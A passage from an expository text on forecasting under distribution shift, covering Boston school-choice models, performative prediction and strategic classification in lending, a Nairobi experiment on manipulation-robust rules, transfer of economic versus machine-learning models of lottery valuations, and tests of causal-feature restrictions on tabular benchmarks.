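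Parag Pathak and Peng Shi avoided both problems by putting their forecasts on record before the policy changed. In 2013 Boston was considering new rules about which public schools each family could apply to, and the mayor and the school district asked them to forecast the effects of the alternatives (*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*). Their work led the city to adopt a plan that changed the options of thousands of applicants. Before the plan took effect, Pathak and Shi (2014) set out updated forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, so they could not quietly drop the exercise if it failed.

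Pathak and Shi used discrete choice models, the family that includes McFadden's BART forecast. Such a model estimates how much families value different features of a school, then forecasts their choices from a new list. In a later version of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018), they found that the models did not consistently beat a much simpler rule of thumb, mostly because of errors in the inputs. To forecast applications, they also had to forecast who would apply, and they got some of the applicants' characteristics wrong. With the correct characteristics, the choice models consistently did better than the rule of thumb.

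They then refitted the models to data from after the reform, and accuracy did not improve significantly. This is unusually direct evidence that a relation estimated under one policy held under another. In distribution-shift terms, the relation between inputs and choices stayed about the same, but the inputs changed in ways the researchers had not forecast. The structural model could have helped the city predict choices under the new rules, but the city also needed a good forecast of its applicants, which the model did not provide.

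## When people respond to the model itself

In Boston, the choice models only forecast what families would do, and the city decided which schools they could apply to. A lender's model forecasts who will repay and also determines who gets a loan, which gives applicants a reason to change whatever the model measures. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 news report about a lender that scored people by how they used their phones. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study its approvals for several months, worked out the scoring, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. In such cases, deploying the model is the intervention, and people adapt to it as they do to any other policy.

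### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A user should then care about the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

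where $\ell$ is the loss on a case $Z$. The parameters appear twice because they change the data as well as the predictions. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ, and their formulas also apply to lending. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size, whose default rates would be 70% and 30% if it charged everyone the same interest. The bank charges more to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. A group's default rate rises by 0.2 points for every point the bank's forecast for that group is above 50%, and falls by 0.2 points for every point it is below.

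If the bank forecasts 70% and 30%, it will see defaults of 74% and 26%. Retraining leads it to forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the resulting default rates, so this model is stable. But the model with the lowest squared error forecasts 83% and 17%, while the true rates under it are 77% and 23%. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its forecasts are exaggerated, but its error is lower because higher interest makes the risky group's defaults more predictable, which is a poor reason to prefer a model. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) reports a stranger result of this kind: when people's true behaviour responds to the rule, the most accurate classifier can favour the people less likely to have the desired outcome.

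Restricting the bank to causal features would not help here. Even if group membership caused default, its relation to default would still depend on the interest rates the model sets. Deploying the model therefore causes a mechanism shift, which the worst-case theorem for causal predictors assumes does not happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) considers a forecast of heart disease from age and smoking history. The forecast can't change either input, but a high forecast may lead to treatment that helps prevent the disease.

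How much this matters depends on whether people act on the forecasts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective US college admissions with a sample of 19,545. Officers saw a score beside each application, and the researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially, so feedback through the officers' decisions was apparently weak. But the experiment varied only what officers saw, and applicants who thought the score mattered might still have tried to improve it.

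### Retraining as a chase

In *strategic classification*, people change their inputs to get a better result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Strategic Classification* as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then alters his features, at a cost, before being classified. In the basic version these changes don't affect the true outcome.

Suppose people who will repay a loan make 80 calls a month and people who will default make 40. A lender approves anyone who makes at least 60 calls, the midpoint, and applicants are willing to make up to 32 extra calls to get a loan. Each month the lender moves the threshold to the midpoint of the latest data.

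| Month | Threshold | Calls by people who won't repay | Whom the lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | Everyone |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | Everyone |
| 3 | 75 | 40 | Only people who will repay |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | Everyone |

Each new threshold separates the two groups perfectly in the data the lender used to choose it, yet the lender approves everyone in two months out of three. It would have done better to stop retraining in month 3, since any threshold from 73 to 80 keeps working. To find such a threshold in advance, the lender has to know how many extra calls applicants will make to get a loan, but not why people who repay make more calls.

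Björkegren and colleagues simulated a similar cycle with three behaviours. Retraining alternated between two kinds of rule, with squared errors of about 4,200 and 1,500 once people responded, and it had not settled after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 6.9, but without manipulation its error was 7.3, compared with 0.25 for ordinary regression. They chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate a case where manipulation does great harm.

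Retraining works better when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. Under related conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. They also used a real credit dataset to simulate applicants who altered features such as their number of credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change.

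A lender that knows the costs still has to compute the best rule. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for one natural class of costs, but prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a rule that is only better than nearby rules.

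### Gaming and improvement

Some responses to a model are welcome. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, take the example of a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company gets better applicants, and Miller and colleagues call the response improvement. They call it gaming if good engineers simply tend to contribute, since the company then gets more contributions from the same engineers. They measure improvement as the average change a rule causes in the true outcome.

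They prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that cause improvement can also work out the direction of causation. Suppose two variables $V$ and $W$ are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. Let $W$ be the quality to improve, and let the costs be such that people can change only $V$. Some rule will then raise $W$ if and only if $V$ causes $W$. Finding out whether such a rule exists for each link would therefore reveal every arrow in the causal graph. Observational data generally can't do that, so the designer must have causal knowledge from another source, perhaps an experiment. The proof assumes that for every arrow from $V$ to $W$, some change in $V$ raises $W$ on average.

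A rule can encourage people to improve without using causal features. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, yet a school that admits students by exam score may get them to study, if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues construct a mathematical example in which the classifier uses only an effect of the outcome and people still improve, because changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone.

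Causal features can also be gamed. Income helps people repay loans, so a cautious lender might approve it as an input. Suppose an extra $300 a month raises the chance of repayment by six percentage points. An applicant who earns the $300 from a second job and one who just adds it to the form both raise the forecast by six points, but only the first becomes more likely to repay. Income is the cause, but the model receives only a report of income, which behaves like a symptom because the applicant can change it without earning more. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that labeling a feature causal or non-causal can be meaningless if people can raise it either by changing a hidden factor that affects the outcome or by changing one that doesn't. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) uses a learning method that accounts for both people's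 changes to their features and the resulting changes in true outcomes.

### A phone app in Nairobi

A lender that only wants accurate forecasts may do better to ask which inputs are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in Kenya, in a study whose earlier version was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They believe it was the first study to deploy a rule built this way and evaluate it under real manipulation.

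The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to build an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their smartphones, including calls, texts, battery levels and locations. They designed it to resemble the apps that many Kenyans borrow from. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to a forecast of a characteristic such as income or intelligence. The best payment for each person was a fixed function of the true characteristic, and a rule's error was the difference between that amount and what the app paid.

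In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. A few offers were negative, so participants lost money for each action. The researchers used these random payments to measure how easily people could change each behaviour.

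The structural model assumes that the cost of departing from one's natural behaviour rises with the square of the departure. For a single behaviour, person $i$ then chooses

$$x_i^* = x_i + \frac{\gamma_i\, b}{c},$$

where $x_i$ is the natural level, $b$ is the payment per action, $c$ is the behaviour's cost parameter and $\gamma_i$ is the person's skill at gaming. For outgoing texts $c$ was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week from someone with $\gamma_i = 1$. For outgoing calls $c$ was 0.48, which implies about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and average call length hardly moved at all. People at the 90th percentile of gaming skill found manipulation twice as easy as people at the 10th.

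These differences in skill do most of the damage. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 29 from each count. When some people send 20 and others 40, a high count could mean either a high natural level or a skilled gamer. The strategy-robust rule, as Björkegren and colleagues call it, takes this into account by minimising the expected error

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k b_k \Big(x_{ik} + \frac{\gamma_i b_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

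Here $y_i$ is the right payment for person $i$, $\alpha$ is a constant and $k$ runs over the behaviours. The ordinary rule, fitted with LASSO, leaves out the second term in the inner brackets. Both rules are linear and use at most three behaviours.

The structure describes how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, not what causes their income. The ordinary income rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent because people with higher incomes sent fewer texts in the flat-payment weeks, although no one thinks that texting less raises income. The strategy-robust rule cut this deduction to 0.11 cents, dropped incoming texts, added a deduction for evening texts, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

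### What the cost model saved

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, say, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the rule and whether participants saw its formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) across all the characteristics.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
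|---|---|---|
| Flat payment, no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward for a characteristic, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward for a characteristic, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The constraint increased error by 8 cents, or about 2%, when people had no reason to game the formula. When people knew the formula, the constraint reduced error by 51 cents, or 11%, a statistically significant difference. The 8-cent figure comes from the training data, so it only roughly measures the error the constraint adds in-domain. When the formula was secret, participants often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, and the small difference between the rules could be due to chance. For income alone, the constraint reduced error by 19 cents when the formula was shown, which was not statistically significant.

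Publishing the formula raised the error by 23% if the ordinary rule was kept, and by 9% if it was replaced with the strategy-robust rule. The difference matters to a lender that has to explain its decisions and so can't rely on secrecy.

The cost model was better at identifying which rules to avoid than at predicting how large their errors would be. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule with the formula shown, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rule was closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13.

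Several features of the design limit how well the result generalizes. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues say they chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed for them, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be for characteristics picked at random. Phone use also predicted little to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. Finally, the experiment compared two simple rules, one with a model of behaviour and one without, and did not include a flexible model such as a random forest.

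They also used their estimates to simulate the alternatives. With retraining, the ordinary rule came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The rule for intelligence ended up worse than it would have been without retraining. They also simulated a ban on the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate, which resembles restricting a model to an approved list of inputs. The ban made the rules harder to game, but it also removed useful information and sometimes increased the predicted error. A behaviour that people can change with some effort still carries some information, but an approved list can only include it or leave it out.

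Measuring costs with random payments is expensive, so the researchers asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, in simulations with the formula shown, an income rule based on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

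## Economic models and flexible models across 44 groups of people

Unlike the phone users in Nairobi, participants in laboratory studies of risk don't change their behaviour because of the model. But an economist may fit a model to one group of people and then need forecasts for another group, or for choices that the first group never faced. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared economic and flexible models on this problem, using 44 groups of participants from 14 published experiments.

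The participants considered lotteries with two possible prizes and stated each lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would accept in its place. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. The models predict this amount from the prizes $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the probability $p$ of getting $z_1$. All the models receive the same inputs, so the economic models are constrained only by their equations.

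### Two theories and two algorithms

In expected utility theory, people weight the usefulness of each prize by its probability, and an extra dollar is worth less to them the more they already have. For positive prizes, the version that Andrews and colleagues use predicts

$$\hat{y} = \Big(p\, z_1^{1-\eta} + (1-p)\, z_2^{1-\eta}\Big)^{1/(1-\eta)}.$$

The number $\eta$, estimated from the data, measures how much people dislike risk. At $\eta = 0$ the prediction is the lottery's average payout, and the prediction falls as $\eta$ rises.

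Cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s, also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. Its prediction $\hat{y}$ solves

$$v(\hat{y}) = w(p)\,v(z_1) + \big(1 - w(p)\big)\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

where $v(z)$ is $z^{\alpha}$ for gains and $-(-z)^{\beta}$ for losses. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a 10% chance gets a weight of 25%, and a 90% chance gets a weight of only 75%. The theory can therefore describe people who overpay for long shots.

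The flexible models, a random forest and kernel regression, are built without assumptions about how people value money. The forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups and predicts the average valuation in a group. Kernel regression bases its prediction on the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

Prospect theory is less restrictive than its four parameters suggest. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a scale that measures how badly a model fits randomly generated patterns of valuations. A model that can fit any pattern scores 0, and one that does no better than a crude baseline scores 1. On lotteries with two prizes, prospect theory scores 0.28. A good fit to data on these lotteries is therefore only weak evidence that the theory is right.

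### Errors in familiar and new groups

Andrews and colleagues first trained and tested the models on different observations from the same group. Each flexible model had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. For a version of prospect theory in which only $\gamma$ could vary, the ratio was 1.12.

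They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors. The last column divides each error by the error of the best model fitted directly to the test group.

| Model | Error in a new group | Error relative to the best model fitted there |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
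| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

If another group comes from the same population of experiments, the error of a model trained on one random group will fall within the model's range with probability at least $0.9 \times 43/45$, or 86%.

The upper ends of the ranges are about twice as high for the flexible models, but the lower ends are nearly equal and all the ranges overlap. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, usually by a small margin. In other pairs, its error was sometimes several times larger than prospect theory's, and in one it was almost 33 times larger. The economic constraint slightly reduced accuracy in familiar conditions, made little difference in many transfers, and prevented some very large errors.

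Using the expected utility model also reduced the need for new data. In 95% of pairs, the transferred model had at most 1.3 times the error of the same model refitted to the new group. The transferred forest had up to 6.4 times the error of a refitted forest in the same percentage of pairs.

### New people and new lotteries

Overfitting seems the obvious explanation. Andrews and colleagues mention a study which found that, in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents, houses whose numbers end in 4 sell at a 2.2% discount. If one group of participants disliked prizes containing a 4, a random forest could learn this pattern and wrongly apply it to everyone else. The economic models couldn't learn it because they have no parameters for digits.

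Data from one of the 14 experiments can be used to test this explanation. Participants in 29 countries saw the same 28 lotteries, and participants in a 30th saw 24 of them. When Andrews and colleagues transferred models only among these 30 groups, the ranges of dollar errors were indistinguishable. A forest that had overfitted to one country's habits should have done badly here too.

The same data were then divided by lottery, so that a model learned from everyone's valuations of one lottery and had to predict valuations of another. The economic models' advantage was larger than in the main comparison. This test is extremely hard for a forest, which predicts the same number for every lottery if it was trained on only one. But the economic models also did better when the training data contained three or five lotteries.

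A small example from the paper shows why the two tests gave different results. Suppose an expected utility model and a decision tree both learn from one fact, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. For expected utility to fit this,

$$0.5 \times 10^{1-\eta} = 3^{1-\eta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - \eta = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.3} \approx 0.58,$$

and $\eta$ is about 0.42. (The paper prints 0.64, which would put the lottery's value at about $1.46.) The tree simply learns to answer $3.

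If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models predict $3 and have a squared error of 1. Expected utility has no advantage, because nothing in the theory says how the second group's tastes differ from the first's. But suppose the next lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts

$$\big(0.1 \times 20^{0.58} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.58}\big)^{1/0.58} \approx 10.87,$$

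with a squared error of about 0.02. The tree still predicts $3, and its squared error is 64.

This success hardly depends on the estimate of $\eta$, because any value from zero upwards gives a prediction between $10 and $11. The misprint therefore doesn't affect the paper's conclusion. The tree fails because nothing constrains it to value a lottery paying at least $10 at $10 or more. Much of the benefit in this example comes from that basic constraint, which a modeller could add to a flexible model without adopting expected utility theory.

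Andrews and colleagues also checked whether the lotteries alone could explain where the forest did badly. They tried to predict the ratio of its error to prospect theory's without using how people had valued the lotteries. Always guessing the same ratio gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Using the training lotteries reduced this to about 1, and using both the training and test lotteries reduced it to 0.76. Using only the test lotteries barely improved on the constant guess.

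Three of the 44 groups had seen only lotteries with the same two prizes. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other pairs of training and test groups. These cases are 7% of the pairs but contribute over 40% of the forest's average excess error. Of the 1,892 pairs, 870 come from within the 30-country experiment, where the lotteries barely changed between groups, which helps to explain why the models so often performed alike.

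Structure helped with covariate shift but made little difference under mechanism shift. This benefit differs from the one in the Lucas critique, where a policy changes the relation itself. The economic models did better here because they could extend a relation to inputs absent from the training data. Christiansen and colleagues proved that doing this requires strong assumptions about the relation's shape.

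The evidence about mechanism shift is limited, because people in the 30 countries didn't differ much in how they valued the lotteries. For all the methods, errors after a transfer were mostly no more than about 25% above those of a model refitted to the new country. Even a model that correctly explained such small differences between groups could have reduced the errors only a little.

### How strong were the competitors?

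Andrews and colleagues ran the flexible models with default settings in the main comparison because choosing the settings by performance within the training group made transfer worse. But the defaults suit this task badly. Kernel regression measures the similarity of two lotteries as $e^{-d^2/3}$, where $d$ is the distance between their inputs. If prizes enter in dollars, as the formula suggests, two lotteries that differ only by $5 in one prize have a similarity of about 0.0002. The model then predicts a value close to zero for any lottery more than a few dollars away from everything in its training data. An analyst who saw such predictions would probably change the model.

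The gap shrank when the models trained on three groups at once. The forest's range of errors narrowed considerably, although the upper ends of both flexible models' ranges were still higher than prospect theory's. Andrews and colleagues also tuned the models better in this test, by choosing settings that worked across the training groups, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. They did not test a forest trained on 43 groups and applied to the remaining one. Someone with all this data would probably want to use it that way, and more varied training lotteries should reduce the need to extrapolate.

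The economic models also benefited from earlier research that isn't in the training data. According to *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, researchers have studied decisions under risk for more than 70 years, mostly with variants of prospect theory. They chose the theory's formulas after seeing many experiments much like these 14. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but there would be no comparable research to inform a structural model of a newly studied behaviour.

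The comparison uses only three inputs and also avoids the problem in the diabetes example. Experimenters set the prizes and probabilities, so no input is a symptom of the outcome, and no hidden confounder influences both an input and the outcome. The results therefore can't show whether removing non-causal inputs makes a model more robust.

The ranking doesn't depend much on how Andrews and colleagues define a group. The flexible models also transferred worse when each of the 14 papers counted as one group, which stops the 30-country experiment from dominating the results. In another check, they let future groups differ from the observed ones in whatever way most favoured the forest. Prospect theory's upper limit for relative error was still lower than the forest's at every percentile from about the 87th up. When error was measured in dollars, this held only from about the 95th.

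*Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu 2026), a dissertation by one of the paper's five authors, is the most recent account of the work and states the conclusion more cautiously. It reports the same numbers but calls them "suggestive evidence" that the flexible models' advantage within a group does not reliably carry over to other groups. Because the ranges overlap, that wording fits the results better than a general claim that economic models transfer better.

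### Larger datasets and language models

The 6% loss from using prospect theory is small compared with what economic models lose on some other tasks. Liang reviews several studies in which theories predict almost as well as machine learning, including studies of how people value simple lotteries and how they cooperate in repeated games. But the theories predict much less accurately than machine learning when people value lotteries with unknown probabilities, and in a large dataset of choices between pairs of lotteries that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. These comparisons measure accuracy on familiar kinds of problems. The only further evidence Liang gives on transfer is the Moroccan exercise by Gechter and colleagues, which had mixed results, and she calls for more empirical work.

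Competitions to predict choices between gambles show that it also matters which theory supplies the structure. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that in a 2015 competition, common machine learning methods did very badly when they received only the prizes and probabilities, probably because they had too little data. No prospect theory model reached the top ten either. BEAST, the organisers' baseline, beat all the unaided machine learning methods. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that BEAST simulates people who compare the gambles' expected values but are also swayed by a few imagined outcomes.

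A hybrid called BEAST-GB combines this theory with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019, final version 2025), it predicts choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks and dozens of behavioural models. It also generalises to experimental settings absent from its training data, better than direct extrapolation of the results from other settings. Andrews and colleagues left this kind of model for future work, and its success suggests that their comparison separated theory and flexibility more sharply than necessary.

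Language models trained on human choices rely on very broad data instead of theory. The best known is Centaur, which researchers trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, acknowledges that Centaur outpredicted the best specialised model for every task, but argues that it models behaviour without modelling cognition. If its training data cover most of the situations that researchers care about, Centaur may seldom need to do the kind of extrapolation that the forest failed at.

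*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a task outside its training data, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the task. When it did the task itself, it sorted cards less accurately than people do and kept to old rules for too long. This is only one task, and unlike Centaur, the specialised model did not have to transfer to it from other tasks.

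Simple behavioural models can transfer badly too. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) studied choices made by language models instead of people in seven standard economic decision problems. They fitted an interpretable behavioural model to choices from several versions of a problem, used it to predict choices in a new version, and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained directly on the new version. The transferred models were substantially less accurate, even though the versions had the same underlying structure. An economic model can extrapolate only if its subjects treat the new problem as the same kind of problem, and language models may be less consistent than people across different presentations of a problem. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings on lotteries.

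## Causal features against all features on real tabular data

The models in the lottery comparison received the same three inputs and differed only in their equations. The milder constraint from the diabetes example limits only the inputs. Nastl and Hardt tested it on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, work, education, social benefits and voting. In all 16, models given every available input had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domain and the new one.

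### How the comparison worked

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, and two come from US surveys of medical care and household income. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as regions, schools or types of health insurance. Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs of each task by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner.

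In the task of predicting whether someone has a high income, only age, sex, race and place of birth met the strict standard for a cause. Education, occupation and working hours went into the "arguably causal" group, because money can also pay for college or allow someone to work less. Medicaid coverage counted as anti-causal, because having a low income qualifies people for it. Marital status and insurance through an employer had no clear causal link in either direction.

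For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and a range of methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method over 50 trials, using only data from the training domain, and then tested it on the new domain. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. The table describes four of the tasks. Its last column gives the approximate range of their chart of out-of-domain accuracy, which shows the different input sets and a model that always gives the same answer.

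| Task | Training domain | New domain | Causal / arguably causal / all inputs | Range of the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Other US regions | New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 60% to 80% |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 95% to 96% |
| Diabetes | White non-Hispanic | Everyone else | 4 / 17 / 25 | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 87% to 89% |

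(The arguably causal set includes the strict one.)

The ranking is the same across tasks, but the choice of inputs matters much more for income than for diabetes or unemployment. In those two tasks, about one percentage point separates the best model from the worst, because one answer is so common that a model can hardly improve on always giving it. Nastl and Hardt also scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the outcome and people without it, so that a constant answer scores 50%. The ranking held, but on diabetes even the best models scored only around 55%, so this task provides little evidence about which inputs make a good model robust.

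### What the restriction cost

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks and published average accuracies. They tried five random settings for each method instead of tuning it, so these are not the best achievable results. XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree method, and Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training group.

| Method | In-domain: causal | Arguably causal | All | Out-of-domain: causal | Arguably causal | All |
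|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, the most accurate method, restricting the inputs to strict causes lowered accuracy by 4.0 points in the training domain and by 7.1 points in the new one. The constraint is supposed to give up some accuracy in the training domain for a larger gain in new ones. Using the wider, arguably causal set lowered accuracy by almost nothing in either domain.

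The neural network comes closest to the predicted trade-off. With the arguably causal set, it lost 1.7 points in the training domain and gained 0.5 in the new one. Group DRO and risk extrapolation also did slightly better in the new domain with that set, but they improved in the training domain too, so the gains look more like a result of poor tuning on the full inputs than of robustness. XGBoost with all inputs was more accurate in the new domain than all three.

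Using only causal features didn't generally reduce the shift gap either. Nastl and Hardt found that models with all inputs had a significantly smaller gap than strictly causal models in seven of 16 tasks. The strictly causal models had the smaller gap in one, the hospital deaths task mentioned earlier, where they simply predicted survival. They also mostly gave the majority answer in seven of the 16 tasks. Models with all inputs and models with the arguably causal set had indistinguishable gaps in 15 tasks.

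### Symptoms help, but not alone

Five of the tasks have anti-causal inputs, which are dangerous according to the theory. As the theory suggests, models that used only these inputs did poorly. They were no better than a constant prediction in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

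The unemployment task suggests how an input can be nearly useless alone but valuable alongside the causal inputs. Its anti-causal inputs are weeks worked in the past year, usual hours, and whether the person worked last week. Someone who did not work last week may be unemployed, but may also be retired or too ill to work. Age and disability, which are on the causal list, help distinguish these cases.

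Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal inputs one at a time. Accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed marital status or employer insurance from the income models, opinions on topics such as abortion or gun control from the voting models, and the identity of the hospital from the sepsis models. It is hard to argue that any of these inputs directly causes the outcome, but they contain information about a person's circumstances that the other columns miss.

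### Letting an algorithm find the causes

People may have sorted the inputs badly, so Nastl and Hardt also tested invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and three related methods, which look for relations that stay the same across domains. None of the five beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains to try them. Their accuracy usually fell between the accuracies of models trained on the two hand-picked sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found something like the causal inputs, or may just predict poorly.

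Algorithms that try to recover the causal graph rarely found any causes. The PC algorithm, a classic method that tests which variables are statistically independent given others, found causes in four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, it identified only high blood pressure, which is the symptom in the toy model. A more recent algorithm, which could handle only 1,000 cases at a time, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

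Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the inputs for a stable relation to the target. Nastl and Hardt could apply it to six tasks, and in four of them (income, food stamps, hospital readmission and a task about colleges) it rejected every subset. If the test is right, no set of recorded inputs in those four tasks has the stable relation that the optimality theorem for causal predictors requires, so even an expert could not have chosen columns that met the theorem's conditions. The samples are large enough for the test to detect even trivial instability, so we can't infer from a rejection how much the relation changed.

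### Checking the sorting

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check their main result, using far more computing than the result itself had required. They dropped each causal input in turn, in case it had been wrongly included, and added each remaining input to the arguably causal set, in case it had been wrongly left out. In the 14 tasks where it was practical, they also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs and looked for any that clearly beat the full set.

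Only one task had feature subsets that beat the full set. It uses data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring tool, to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly on the first attempt, and the new domain consists of different schools. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. One of them contained every feature on the causal list except the tested skill, which is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

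Nastl and Hardt leave this oddity unexplained, but they report that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A model may have learned detailed patterns for skills that are common in the training schools and then had to apply them to skills it had hardly seen. This would happen even if the relation between skill and success were perfectly causal, because the theorem describes a predictor that matches the true relation everywhere, and a model trained on a finite sample doesn't.

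### Earlier benchmarks and newer models

Other tests of robustness methods have also been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks, and compared methods for generalising to new domains, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. When all methods were given the same realistic tuning, none systematically beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data with TableShift in 2023.

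*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, reported that across many models and datasets, accuracy in the new domain rises almost linearly with accuracy in the old one. Both Gardner and colleagues and Nastl and Hardt saw a similar positive relation in tabular data. Where this relation holds, removing useful inputs makes a model less accurate in both domains. To make up for that loss, a restriction to causal features would have to raise accuracy in the new domain above what the linear relation predicts.

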